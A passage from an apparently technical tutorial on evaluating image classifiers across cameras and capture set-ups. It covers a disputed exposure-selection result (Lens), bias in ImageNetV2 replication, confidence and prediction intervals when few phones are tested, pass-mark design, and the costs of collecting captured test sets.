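A different class mix can change the overall score by itself, as the share of cloudy samples did in the turbidity example. Differences between patients are harder to remove afterwards. Rescanning the same slides avoids them, but in Camelyon17 the patients and staining change along with the hospital.

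Some rows are confounds only for certain claims. For example, a wide-angle webcam makes a mug look smaller in the frame. If users will put the new webcam where the old one stood, they will also see the smaller mug, so the tester should keep that difference in the test. If users will move the webcam closer until the mug fills the frame, the tester should do the same.

### The Lens claim

Print size and metering may sound like details, but they are among the suspects in a disagreement over a published result. The program that Baek and colleagues tested on their printed pictures, which they call Lens, chooses the camera's exposure for the benefit of the model. The camera photographs a scene at every setting on a list *S* (27 settings in the main experiments), the model classifies all the photographs, and Lens keeps the one on which the model is most confident:

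$$\hat{s} = \arg\max_{s \in S} \; \max_{c} \; \Pr(c \mid v_s),$$

where $v_s$ is the photograph at setting *s* and *c* runs over the classes. Lens therefore needs neither correct labels nor any retraining.

Compared with auto exposure, Lens raised the average accuracy of 12 model configurations from 34.2% to 59.8% on the 1,000 prints and from 59.8% to 85.6% on the screen photographs. Every model improved on both collections.

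Baek and colleagues also identified, in hindsight, the single manual setting with the best average accuracy across both collections. On the prints, this fixed setting reached 58.3%, only 1.5 points below Lens, but on the screen it was 12 points below. A camera left on one good setting could therefore have achieved most of the gain on the prints, which raises the question of why auto exposure did so much worse.

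Baek and colleagues acknowledge that Lens is vulnerable when a model is confident but wrong. Suppose a model gives "cup" a probability of 0.55 on a well-exposed photograph of a cup, and "bucket" a probability of 0.80 on a very dark one. Lens keeps the dark photograph, which the model has misclassified.

### Twenty prints in four set-ups

In *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026) drew 20 of the 1,000 pictures at random, reprinted them and photographed them with a Sony a7R VI instead of the original Canon. They used one studio lamp at five strengths. At each strength, they took three shots of each picture on auto exposure and one at each of the same 27 manual settings, for a total of 3,000 photographs per set-up.

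The four set-ups combine two print sizes with two zooms. For the small print, Yuan and colleagues turned each pixel of the picture into one dot at 600 dots per inch, so a typical picture 500 pixels wide came out 2.1 cm wide in the middle of a white page. The large print was 13 cm wide. They then ran the same 12 model configurations on their own photographs and on the released photographs of the same 20 pictures. Accuracy is in percent, and the crop width is for a typical picture:

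| Set-up | Crop width (pixels) | Auto exposure | Lens | Best fixed setting | Best setting for each picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released benchmark | 278 | 28.4 | 49.0 | 51.5 | 74.6 |
| (a) Small print, 28 mm lens | 310 | 53.9 | 52.3 | 55.2 | 79.2 |
| (b) Small print, 70 mm lens | 840 | 60.9 | 59.5 | 60.5 | 81.3 |
| (c) Large print, 28 mm lens | 1,925 | 86.3 | 85.1 | 86.7 | 94.7 |
| (d) Large print, zoomed in | 5,185 | 87.6 | 87.0 | 87.3 | 95.8 |

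Print size mattered far more than zoom. With the lens at 28 mm, the larger print raised accuracy on auto exposure by 32 points. Zooming in on the small print raised it by only 7 points, although the crop became almost three times as wide. The small print had probably already lost detail that zooming can't restore. Printers usually mix colours from dots of a few inks, so a single dot can't reproduce the colour of a pixel. A tester who compared two cameras using prints of different sizes could easily mistake the effect of print size for an effect of the camera.

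Lens lost its 20.6-point lead from the released benchmark in all four set-ups. Auto exposure was ahead by 0.6 to 1.6 points on average, which is too little to call it better, because one picture changes a single model's score by five points and Lens still led on four or five of the 12 configurations in each set-up. Most of the change was in auto exposure, which gained 25.5 points from the released benchmark to set-up (a), while Lens gained 3.3. In all four set-ups, auto exposure was within 1.3 points of the best fixed setting.

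Yuan and colleagues also ran a pilot without prints, photographing scaled replicas of a dog, two cars and a frog under three kinds of light, one of them from behind the object. Accuracy averaged 62.5% with auto exposure and 51.4% with Lens. With four objects and three lights, that is about 7.5 right answers out of 12 compared with 6.2, so the pilot is weak evidence on its own. Lens also chose among 288 manual settings in the pilot instead of 27, which may have given it more chances to pick a photograph on which the model was confidently wrong.

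An odd choice of pictures can't explain why the lead vanished in the main experiment, because Lens led by 20.6 points on the released photographs of the same 20 pictures, compared with 25.6 on all 1,000. The changed equipment is a bigger limitation than the small number of pictures. The camera, lamp, paper, distance and focusing method all differed, and Yuan and colleagues had to reconstruct the printing procedure because the original one was not fully public. Their experiment shows that the advantage on prints doesn't carry over to every reasonable set-up, but the original measurements could still be right. Yuan and colleagues didn't test the screen photographs.

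Choosing the exposure may still be worthwhile. With the best setting for each picture, accuracy would have been 8 to 25 points higher than with auto exposure, and Yuan and colleagues see room for better methods. That best-setting accuracy is somewhat inflated, though, because choosing among 27 answers after seeing the correct one also counts lucky guesses. A model with an independent 10% chance of being right at each setting would score 94% this way.

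### Four explanations, none tested separately

Yuan and colleagues list four possible reasons why auto exposure did so badly on the original prints.

The first is the quality of the prints and photographs. The released crops look blurrier than the new ones, possibly because of the printer, the focus or later resizing. The retest varied print size and zoom, but neither change restored the lead. The other possible causes of blur remain untested.

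Another is the metering area, the part of the frame from which the camera measures brightness. The released crops are about 278 pixels wide, from a frame 6,240 pixels wide. Unless someone shrank them later, the picture filled only about 0.2% of the frame. If a camera exposes for an average brightness of 18% and the frame is mostly white paper that reflects 72% of the light, it cuts the exposure by two stops. The small picture in the middle then comes out a quarter as bright as it would with metering on a mid-grey area. The released auto-exposure crops do often look dark.

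But set-up (a) also had a tiny picture on a white page, and auto exposure did nearly as well there as the best fixed setting. So with the Sony's multi-area metering, a white page alone doesn't cause the problem. The Canon may have weighted the frame differently, but Yuan and colleagues couldn't check this without the uncropped photographs and their exposure settings.

Lighting is a third possible cause of the drop. The original set-up had two lamps at varying strengths, and the new one had a single lamp with a softbox. However, Yuan and colleagues found no clear sign that the original light was much harder to handle. Finally, the two cameras may differ in how they choose the ISO, adjust the tones and compress the file.

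Someone with the original sheets could separate several of these causes by photographing them with both cameras under the same lamp, once with metering over the whole frame and once on the picture only. If auto exposure on the Canon does as well as the best fixed setting only when it meters on the picture, the metering area is the cause. If auto exposure does worse on both cameras in both modes, the prints or the lighting are more likely causes.

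Until then, later results on the same photographs need the same caution. In *Measurement Plasticity*, Im, Lee and colleagues (2026) present MVP, a successor to Lens; one of them, Hyung-Sin Kim, also worked on Lens. They say that selecting photographs by confidence alone is prone to overconfident mistakes. MVP instead picks several photographs whose internal statistics in the model resemble those of ordinary ImageNet pictures, and takes a majority vote among the model's answers on them. On the original prints, the model CLIP scored 37.7% with auto exposure, 61.1% with Lens and 67.3% with MVP. The large gain over auto exposure relies on the same shots that Yuan and colleagues question, so it isn't independent support for Lens. MVP's lead over Lens is less affected by this problem, because both methods choose among the manual settings.

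### ImageNetV2, a drop without a deliberate change of camera

Accuracy can fall by more than ten points even when nobody sets out to change the camera. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a second ImageNet test set, now known as ImageNetV2. They took 10,000 photographs from Flickr, one of ImageNet's sources, matched the upload dates closely to those of the originals, and gave online workers the same labelling task. Models lost 11 to 14 points, and the best fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Chance could account for only about one point of the drop. Over-tuning to the old test set was also unlikely, because the better models' lead was, if anything, slightly larger on the new set. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder.

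Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to how Recht and colleagues selected the pictures. To make the new set as easy as the old one, Recht and colleagues matched the two on selection frequency, the share of workers who agree that a picture shows the object in its label. Only about ten workers judged each picture, so each measured frequency was partly due to chance.

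Here is how luck can bias a match. Suppose 60% of all workers would accept a doubtful picture and 90% would accept a clear one. The old test set, which its makers had already filtered, has 200 doubtful pictures and 800 clear ones. The new pool from Flickr has 800 doubtful and 200 clear. The tester shows every picture to ten workers and matches old pictures that eight of them accepted with new pictures that eight accepted. The chance of exactly eight is 12.1% for a doubtful picture and 19.4% for a clear one, which gives:

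| Pictures that 8 of 10 workers accepted | Doubtful | Clear | True average acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old test set | 24 | 155 | 86% |
| New pool | 97 | 39 | 69% |

The measured frequencies are identical, but the new pictures are clearly worse. More workers per picture would shrink the difference.

Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 new workers about each picture. In the original measurements, the new set's average selection frequency was slightly higher than the old set's (73% against 71%), but in the repeat it was lower (80.7% against 85.2%). Correcting for this reduced the average drop from 11.7 points to 3.6, give or take 1.5. A simpler correction left 4.6 points, so the remainder depends on the statistical model. When they repeated the matching on the original data with five workers per picture instead of ten, the drop grew from 12 to 14 points, as expected if their explanation is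 right.

Some of the remainder may come from labelling rules. If workers' standards changed, the old pictures have passed both sets of standards, but the new pictures have passed only the later set. Matching on selection frequency can't remove every difference in difficulty either. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) reports that models generally do better on the classes whose labels workers accept most often, but with clear exceptions.

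Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, blame a different part of the procedure, the scoring. A photograph may show both a desk and a laptop, but the usual score accepts only one answer. When they accepted any valid label, the drop across 315 models narrowed from about 6–14 points to 0–11. In their data, 48% of the new pictures had several valid labels, compared with 16% of the old ones.

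However, those labels come from two separate annotation projects, and the annotators of the new pictures may have accepted labels more readily. An earlier team labelled a sample from both sets and found several valid labels on 34.4% of the new pictures and 30.0% of the old ones, a much smaller difference. Differences in annotation may therefore confound the study of labelling rules.

A tester who had gathered ImageNetV2 with new phones could easily have blamed the phones for the whole drop. Photographing the same scenes with the old phone would have prevented this mistake. If the tester can't do that and has to match two sets of pictures instead, one group of workers should judge the pictures for selection and a different group should check that the selected sets match.

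### What a test report must state

Yuan and colleagues had to work out parts of the original procedure from the pixel dimensions of the released crops. To let others repeat the capture without such guesswork, a report should give:

- where the subjects came from, how many there are in each class, who labelled them under which rules, and which photographs the tester discarded and why
- the camera body, lens, firmware, focal length, distance and angle to the object, and whether the camera focused by itself
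- the ISO, exposure time, aperture, white balance, metering mode and number of shots, including the values the camera chose on auto exposure
- each lamp's model, position and colour, with a light-meter reading at the object (a percentage of full power helps only someone with the same lamp at the same distance)
- for prints, the file sent to the printer, the printed size, the resolution, the printer and the paper; for a screen, its model, size and brightness
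- the file format, the crop coordinates and any later resizing
- the exact model version, the classes it could choose from, and which answers counted as right

In the pilot with real objects, any of 118 dog classes counted as a correct answer for the dog, but only three classes did for the frog, so a random guess was about 40 times as likely to be right on the dog.

The tester should also publish the uncropped photographs with their metadata. In the Lens case, these would have shown how much of the frame was white paper and which exposure the Canon used.

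## Scoring the test when there are few cameras

Suppose a tester tries an improved version of the apple model on five phones that the developer kept out of training. With each phone, the tester photographs a fresh batch of 2,000 apples, half of them bruised. The model labels 91% of the apples correctly on phone 1, 89% on phone 2, 84% on phone 3, 90% on phone 4 and 76% on phone 5.

The developer wants to sell the model to people with all sorts of phones. For predicting how it will do on a new phone, the test's ten thousand photographs provide only five examples, one for each phone tested, and the model did badly on one of them.

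### Which score to report

| Score | How to calculate it | Result for the five phones |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy per camera | Right answers divided by photographs | 91, 89, 84, 90 and 76% |
| Mean over cameras | Average of the five accuracies | 86.0% |
| Worst camera | Lowest of the five accuracies | 76% |
| Drop from a matched baseline | The training phone's accuracy on the same apples, minus the new phone's | 1, 3, 8, 2 and 16 points, if the training phone gets 92% on every batch |
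| Agreement between paired images | Share of apples that get the same label from two phones' photographs | Unknown, because each phone photographed different apples |

Each phone took 2,000 photographs, so the mean accuracy over phones equals the pooled accuracy, which is the share of right answers among all the photographs. If phone 5 had taken 8,000, the pooled accuracy would have been about 82%, only because phone 5 would have counted four times as much as each of the others. Koh and colleagues avoid this problem in a dataset of wheat-field images by averaging over recording sessions.

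Accuracies alone don't determine how often the model's labels agree across phones. Suppose phones 1 and 5 had photographed the same apples, and the model's accuracies were still 91% and 76%. The model would label at least 15% of the apples differently on the two phones. If it never got the same apple wrong on both, that figure would reach its maximum of 33%. Agreement could therefore be from 67% to 85%, and the tester has to measure it.

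The worst camera's score depends on how many cameras are tested. If phones' accuracies follow a normal curve around 86% with a standard deviation of 6.2 points, the worst of five will be at about 79% on average and the worst of 20 at about 74%. When a test varies camera settings, the worst score mostly reflects how extreme the chosen settings are. In the screen photographs of Baek and colleagues, with the room lights on, a ResNet-50 was right 79.0% of the time at its best settings and 4.5% at its worst. A test with hundreds of groups can use a steadier measure, such as the 10th-percentile score across reviewers that Koh and colleagues use for a model of product reviews. Five phones are too few for that.

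### Two models that swap places

Suppose a second apple model scores 86, 85, 83, 85 and 81% on the same five phones. Its mean is 84.0%, two points below the first model's, but its lowest score is 81%, compared with 76% for the first. A company that wants the fewest sorting errors overall would pick the first model, if its customers' phones resemble these five, while a company that has promised every customer 80% would pick the second.

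This happens with real models too. Wilm, Marzahl and colleagues (2021), in *Domain Adversarial RetinaNet as a Reference Algorithm*, trained two programs to find dividing cells for the MIDOG challenge. One had ordinary training with normalised and randomly altered images. The other also had training that discouraged it from picking up which scanner an image came from. These are their F1 scores:

| Scanner | Ordinary training | Training against scanner traces |
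|---|---|---|
| Hamamatsu XR | 0.768 | 0.783 |
| Leica GT450 | 0.699 | 0.697 |
| 3DHISTECH Pannoramic 1000 (new) | 0.646 | 0.734 |
| Hamamatsu RS (new) | 0.631 | 0.629 |
| Mean | 0.686 | 0.710 |
| Worst | 0.631 | 0.629 |

The second program has a better mean score but does worse on the worst scanner, by about 0.002. With 20 cases per scanner, that difference is far too small to rank the programs.

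*Mitosis domain generalization in histopathology images* seems to report a larger swap. The challenge's winner scored 0.634 on its worst scanner, while a team with a lower overall score reached 0.690 on its own worst. However, the 95% interval printed beside the 0.690 runs from 0.493 to 0.681, which excludes the score. Three other intervals in the same table also exclude their scores, and some of the scores per scanner differ from those Wilm and colleagues give for what appear to be the same programs. The larger swap isn't safe evidence until someone explains these discrepancies.

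### How uncertain is the 86%?

The usual calculation pools the photographs. With 10,000 of them and an accuracy of 0.86, the 95% margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.86 \times 0.14}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.7 \text{ percentage points.}$$

This treats every photograph as an independent draw. But all 2,000 photographs from phone 5 went through the same lens, sensor and ISP, and the model finds them harder as a group. If the claim is about phones in general, the phones are the sample, and there are five of them:

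1. The mean of the five accuracies is 86.0.
2. The phones differ from it by +5, +3, −2, +4 and −10 points. The squares of these differences add up to 154.
3. Dividing by 4 (one less than the number of phones) gives 38.5, and the square root of that is a standard deviation of 6.2 points.
4. Dividing by √5 gives a standard error of 2.8 points.
5. The multiplier for five phones is 2.776 instead of 1.96, because the standard deviation is itself a rough estimate from five numbers. (It comes from the *t* distribution with 4 degrees of freedom.) The margin is 2.776 × 2.8 ≈ 7.7 points.

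The average accuracy over all phones could therefore plausibly be from 78.3% to 93.7%. This range assumes that the tester drew the phones at random from those the claim covers, and that accuracy is roughly normally distributed across phones.

Each margin is correct for a different claim. If the developer will support only these five phones, ±0.7 is right because there are no other phones to be uncertain about. *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (2017) discusses this choice in economics.

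Taking more photographs with the same phones hardly narrows the margin. Only about 0.6 of the variance of 38.5 in step 3 comes from chance in which apples the tester photographed, and the rest comes from real differences between phones. With 200 photographs per phone instead of 2,000, the margin would grow only from 7.7 to about 8.2 points. With 200 photographs from each of 50 phones, the same total of 10,000, it would be about 1.9 points if the phones varied as much as these five.

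Language model tests have a similar problem, because several questions often concern the same passage of text. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a standard error that accounts for such groups. On one reading test, it was three times as large as the ordinary standard error (1.34 points against 0.44). But his formula relies on a large number of groups. For the five phones, it gives a standard error of 2.5 points, and his multiplier of 1.96 turns this into an interval of ±4.9 points, which is too narrow. With so few phones, the tester should use the *t* multiplier instead.

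Miller also recommends comparing two models question by question, and the same method works phone by phone. The first apple model's lead over the second is 5, 4, 1, 5 and −5 points, an average of 2.0. The same steps as before give a margin of 5.3 points for this average, so the test doesn't show which model has the better average on phones in general.

### What repeated shots are worth

Taking many shots of the same picture creates the same problem on a smaller scale. If a model recognises a goldfish in one photograph, it will probably recognise it in the next one too, so the second photograph adds less than a photograph of something else. With *n* pictures, *m* shots of each, and a correlation ρ between the scores of two shots of the same picture, the photographs are worth

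$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n\,m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. If ρ is 0, every shot counts in full. If ρ is 1, the extra shots add nothing.

The validation part of ImageNet-ES has 64 manual captures of each of 1,000 pictures with the room lights on, and another 64 with them off. If the correlation between shots of the same picture is 0.5, the first 64,000 photographs are equivalent to 64,000 / 32.5, or about 1,970, independent images. Adding the other 64,000 raises this by only about 15, because at that correlation no number of shots of a picture can be equivalent to more than two independent images.

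Miller works through a related case, in which a model answers each question several times. If the questions' difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, the correlation between answers to the same question is one third. A second answer to every question then reduces the variance of the average score by a third, and unlimited answers reduce it by two thirds. Miller warns against pooling the repeated answers as though they were independent.

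(None of this counts against sweeps. Their purpose is to compare settings, and for that, repeating the same picture is an advantage.)

The formula also explains the wide margin for the apple model. The correlation between two photographs from the same phone is only about 0.03, but with 2,000 photographs per phone, all 10,000 are equivalent to only about 156 independent ones.

Camelyon17 is a more extreme case. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) points out that the 85,054 patches in its test set come from just ten slides from one hospital. Even if the correlation between patches within a slide were only 0.1, they would carry about as much information as 100 independent patches. One hospital is also not enough to estimate how much hospitals vary, so step 3 would require dividing zero by zero. ImageNet-ES has the same problem because it uses a single camera.

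### Predicting the next phone

A customer with a sixth phone isn't much interested in the average over all phones. The range for one new phone has to include the variation between phones as well as the uncertainty about the average:

$$86.0 \pm 2.776 \times 6.2 \times \sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{5}} \approx 86.0 \pm 18.9.$$

This 95% prediction interval runs from about 67% to 105%, though accuracy can't exceed 100%. Testing more phones would narrow it, but the margin for a new phone can't fall below 1.96 × 6.2, or about 12 points, if phones really differ this much. Only the margin for the average shrinks towards zero as phones are added.

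The calculation needs the same two assumptions as before, but it depends more heavily on the normal curve. The upper end of 105% shows that the curve doesn't quite fit. *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies* stresses that such intervals always depend on performance being normally distributed across groups, and examines which scale comes closest to this. One option is to convert each accuracy *p* to log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), calculate the interval on that scale, and convert back. For the five phones, this gives 61% to 97%. The upper end is now possible, but the lower end has moved by six points, and five phones are too few to show which scale is right. The tester should choose the scale before seeing the scores.

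Medical researchers calculate such intervals to predict how a treatment or a diagnostic model will do in a new setting. Their usual formula uses the larger multiplier for *k* − 2 degrees of freedom, where *k* is the number of groups, which would lower the bottom end for the five phones to about 64%. Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, find no convincing theoretical basis for using *k* − 2. Using *k* − 1 gives the right coverage on average when scores are normally distributed and the noise within each group is negligible, as it nearly is with 2,000 photographs per phone.

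A 95% prediction interval contains the new result 95% of the time on average, over many repetitions of the whole test, but any single interval may cover far more or less than 95% of new results. Mátrai and colleagues simulated analyses of five medical trials with a method that kept average coverage close to 95%. About 60% of its intervals covered more than 99% of the true effects, and a few covered only 20 to 60%. If the tester happens to draw five phones that are much alike, the interval will be too short, and the tester won't be able to tell from the scores.

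They also give a real example in which the average effect is clear but the effect in a new trial is uncertain. Seven trials compared the antidepressant vortioxetine with a placebo. On a 60-point depression scale, patients on the drug improved by 3.57 points more on average (95% interval 2.17 to 4.97). But the widest prediction interval for a new trial ran from 8.1 points better than placebo to 0.94 points worse.

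Some medical studies therefore report both intervals. An example in *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* does so for a model tested across 13 regions of the United Kingdom. *Development and internal validation of a clinical prediction model for serious complications* describes a model for emergency abdominal surgery. Its developers left out one hospital at a time, tested the model on that hospital, and calculated prediction intervals for a new hospital. They used only the seven of their eleven hospitals that had at least 50 patients. Small samples are also a difficulty in camera tests, for example when a phone has only 30 photographs.

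### Two results without the normal curve

One result needs only that the phones are exchangeable, which means that every order in which the tester could have drawn them was equally likely. Drawing at random ensures this. Imagine that the tester draws six phones and tests the last one later. Each of the six is equally likely to be the worst, so the chance that the last one is the worst is one in six. In general, with *k* phones tested and no ties, a new phone scores below the worst one so far with probability

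$$\frac{1}{k+1}.$$

With five test phones, the chance that a new phone scores below all of them is about 17%. Lowering it to 5% takes 19 phones. With the 48 test camera traps in iWildCam, it is 2%, and exchangeability is a fair assumption because Koh and colleagues assigned the traps to the test at random. The probability applies to the whole procedure, before anyone has seen the scores, and it doesn't limit how far below the worst phone a new one might score.

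The second result is for a test in which every phone passes. Let *f* be the share of all phones that would fail. The chance that *k* randomly drawn phones all pass is (1 − *f*)<sup>*k*</sup>. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest share of failing phones that the result doesn't rule out at 95% confidence:

$$f = 1 - 0.05^{1/k}.$$

| Phones tested, all of which passed | Up to this share of all phones may fail |
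|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

If the mark is 70%, all five phones pass, but nearly half of the phones on the market might still fall short of it.

Medical researchers do this calculation when none of the patients in a trial has a side effect. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends such a formula because it works at any confidence level. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives a shortcut, 3/*n*, for samples of more than 30. The shortcut gives 5.1% for 59 phones but 60% for five, so it is suitable only for larger samples. The same paper advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects. Readers of a phone test should similarly ask how many photographs each pass is based on, because a bad phone can pass a test with 30 photographs by luck.

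*Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas, 2018) extends this reasoning from a new group's score to a single measurement in a new group, such as the turbidity model's error on one photograph from a new phone. The tester can't just pool all the old errors, because errors from the same phone tend to be similar. In the paper's simplest method, the tester picks one photograph at random from each phone and uses the range of those errors. The new error is equally likely to take any place when ranked among them, so with 39 phones it has a 1/40 chance of being the lowest and a 1/40 chance of being the highest. The range therefore contains it 95% of the time. With fewer than 39 phones, the method can't give a useful two-sided 95% range, however many photographs each phone took.

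Picking one photograph per phone throws away most of the data. Dunn and colleagues can repeat the draw many times and combine the results. This lowers the guaranteed coverage from 95% to 90%, although coverage in practice stays close to 95%. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (2023) studies the same problem, using the example of a child from a new classroom. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) adds the case where some observations from the new group are already available, such as a customer's first few photographs.

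### Phones that happened to be at hand

In practice, the five phones often belong to colleagues. What this section has said about other phones assumes that the five were drawn at random, but colleagues' phones are probably newer, more expensive and more alike than customers' phones. The average score may then be too high and the spread too small, and no formula can correct this from the scores alone. Researchers also choose cameras for convenience. Kotseruba and Tsotsos used a Canon DSLR mainly because it gave them better control over the settings, and they say that phones and webcams would have been more relevant for practical applications.

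A tester with a list of customers' phones can easily use a computer to draw from it at random. If the claim is about users, each phone model's chance of being picked should be proportional to its number of users. Sticking to the draw is harder. Replacing a phone that can't be found with the next one on the list biases the sample towards phones that are easy to buy, so it's better to report the phone as missing.

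Some conclusions hold even for phones chosen for convenience. The accuracy measured on each tested phone is still valid, with a margin of one to two points for 2,000 photographs, and a phone that clearly fails still refutes a claim about every phone. Sales figures can also put bounds on the average accuracy over all customers, without a random draw of phones. Suppose each of the five tested phones belongs to 12% of customers. Then 48% of customers have a phone on which the model reached 80%, 12% have phone 5, and 40% have an untested phone. The average accuracy over all customers is at least 0.6 × 86% ≈ 52%, if the model is always wrong on the untested phones, and at most 92%, if it is always right. This range is wide, and it still assumes that one unit of a phone represents all units of that phone model.

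### Setting the pass mark

Before the test, the tester should fix the claim, its pass mark, the score the mark applies to, the confidence level, and the numbers of phones and photographs. Under a simple rule, the model passes if the whole 95% interval lies above the mark and fails if the whole interval lies below it. Otherwise, the test is undecided. A model whose true average is exactly at the mark has about a 2.5% chance of passing under this rule.

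The same 10,000 photographs give different verdicts on different claims, all with a mark of 80%:

| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The average over these five phones is at least 80% | 85.3 to 86.7% | Pass |
| The average over all phones on the list is at least 80% | 78.3 to 93.7% | Undecided |
| Each of these five phones reaches 80% | Phone 5: 74.1 to 77.9% | Fail |
| The next phone will reach 80% | 67% to the ceiling | Undecided |
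| At most 5% of phones fall short of 80% | One of five fell short | Undecided |

One failure among five phones doesn't support the claim, but it doesn't refute it either. If exactly 5% of phones fell short, a random draw of five would include at least one of them 23% of the time.

A developer who chose the claim after seeing the scores could have picked the first row and announced a pass. Writing "accuracy of at least 80% on new phones" in advance isn't enough to prevent this, because that phrase fits four of the five rows.

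Before the test, the tester can also check whether a decision is likely, using a guess at how much scores vary between phones, perhaps from a pilot. If the standard deviation is 6.2 points and the true average is about 86%, seven phones would give a margin of about 5.7 points, just small enough to clear a mark of 80%. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take 19 phones.

An undecided result means that the test was too small to answer the question, so it counts as neither a pass nor a failure. The tester can draw more phones, but if they keep adding them until the interval clears the mark, a bad model will eventually pass by luck. The tester should therefore fix the number of rounds in advance and require more confidence in each, for example 97.5% in each of two rounds. Alternatively, the developer can make a narrower claim, such as the one about these five phones, and say that it is narrower.

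The developer can't drop phone 5 and recalculate, because there are presumably more phones like it among the untested ones. Without phone 5 the model would pass easily, since the other four phones average 88.5%, with a standard deviation of 3.1 points instead of 6.2. If the developer finds out what is wrong with phone 5, for example that it can't focus at close range, they can exclude every phone with that fault from the claim. The tester then needs to draw a new sample from the remaining phones, because the developer chose the exclusion after seeing these scores.

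## What a captured test set costs and how it goes out of date

An undecided test usually needs more phones, and every phone adds to the bill. A tester can budget under six headings:

| Cost | What the tester pays for | What makes it grow |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Cameras, lenses, lamps, a tripod, a light meter | Number of cameras |
| Access | Travel, and time on other people's machines | Number of sites |
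| Capture time | Arranging scenes and photographing them | Scenes, light levels, cameras and settings, all multiplied together |
| Labelling | People who decide the correct answers | Number of subjects (paired photographs can often share a label) |
| Consent | Ethics approval, paperwork, payments to participants | Number of people and institutions |
| Checking | People who look for blurred, misnamed or badly cropped files | Number of photographs |

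Capture time grows fastest. Kotseruba and Tsotsos needed 40 to 60 minutes to take their camera through all its settings for one SNAP scene at one light level. With 100 scenes and two light levels, that makes 200 sweeps, or 133 to 200 hours. One person would need three to five working weeks, not counting the time to arrange the objects. Here is what some extensions would have cost:

| Design | Sweeps | Capture time in hours |
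|---|---|---|
| SNAP as published | 200 | 133–200 |
| With a third light level | 300 | 200–300 |
| With a second camera | 400 | 267–400 |
| With both | 600 | 400–600 |
| As published, but in half-stop steps | 200, each 6.5 times as long | 867–1,300 |

The last row assumes that time grows in proportion to the number of photographs. Using half stops would increase the exposure times from 18 to 35, the ISO values from seven to 13 and the apertures from five to nine, which gives 4,095 combinations instead of 630.

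Some of this time is avoidable. The camera goes through 18 exposure times, which add up to about 61 seconds, for each of the 35 pairs of ISO and aperture, so the shutter is open for about 36 minutes per sweep. The 15- and 30-second exposures take up 26 of those minutes. In the bright light, most of these must have come out almost white, and Kotseruba and Tsotsos discarded such photographs. A tester who takes a few trial shots first can skip the unusable combinations.

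### Published figures

One of the few published costs is for underwater images. According to *FathomNet*, a 2022 paper on a public database of such images, the Monterey Bay Aquarium Research Institute spent about $165,000 on labelling its contribution. Expert labelling cost about $1 per image for open water and $3 for the seafloor. The images come from an archive of 6,190 dives by remotely operated vehicles, which took about $144 million of ship time, or $23,000 per dive. That total also covers archive images that aren't in FathomNet. *FathomNet* also estimates that labelling ImageNet cost about $852,000 with crowdworkers and would have cost $6.15 million with experts at the institute's rates.

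Medical collections show how much labour labelling can involve. *On the construction of a large-scale database* describes 1,500 lung studies in which doctors outlined signs of blood clots. This took 82.5 hours, an average of 3.5 minutes per study. But five of the eight trainee specialists who started dropped out or were sent home, because their labels weren't good enough or they had no time to continue. Two senior doctors also had to give instructions and review ambiguous cases.

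Tissue slides can be mailed between sites, but living patients have to travel. For the dataset in *Easy-to-use and easy-to-interpret quality control*, one healthy man had his brain scanned in 176 sessions on 116 MRI scanners at 96 sites, over 32 months. *A resource for development and comparison of multimodal brain 3 T MRI* describes a smaller effort, in which ten people visited six scanners for a total of 80 sessions. Even when the same people travel between sites, the pairing may be imperfect. In *Harmonization of resting-state functional MRI data across multiple imaging sites*, nine people went to 12 sites for 411 sessions, but the scanning protocols still differed because some machines didn't allow the same settings and some sites had their own conventions.

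Consent adds paperwork and delay. The eight volunteers in *Reliability of multi-site UK Biobank MRI brain phenotypes* gave written consent, visited four British sites and received payment for their time. A university ethics committee had to approve the study, and lockdown rules limited when the volunteers could travel.

Checking is easy to forget in a budget. For the 192,000 photographs of ImageNet-ES-Diverse, a single pass at one second each takes 53 hours.

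### Spending a fixed budget

The apple test used 2,000 photographs from each of five phones. Suppose each phone costs €400 to buy and set up, and each photograph costs €0.50, including labelling the fresh apple. The test would have cost 5 × (€400 + 2,000 × €0.50) = €7,000.

If the aim is to estimate the average accuracy over all phones, this was a poor way to spend the money. Let $c_{\text{phone}}$ and $c_{\text{photo}}$ be the two costs, τ² the variance of true accuracy between phones, and σ² the variance of a single right-or-wrong answer within a phone. The number of photographs per phone that gives the smallest standard error for the money is

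$$m = \sqrt{\frac{c_{\text{phone}}}{c_{\text{photo}}} \cdot \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}}.$$

For the apple model, τ² is about 38 and σ² is about 1,170 (in squared percentage points), so *m* is about 157. The tester could afford 14 phones with 160 photographs each, for a total of €6,720. If the phones vary as much as the first five did, the margin shrinks from 7.7 points to about 3.9.

The drawback is that each phone's individual score is less precise, with a margin of error of about five points instead of one or two. A developer who has promised that each of five named phones will reach 80% still needs many photographs from each.

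### Locked-in test cases

Oala and colleagues call the cases in a catalogue test "locked-in" once someone has collected them. Suppose a customer reports errors at ISO 8000. The test part of ImageNet-ES has photographs at ISO 2000 and 16000, but averaging the two wouldn't produce one at ISO 8000, so somebody has to take new photographs. Oala and colleagues say an additional acquisition takes days or even weeks.

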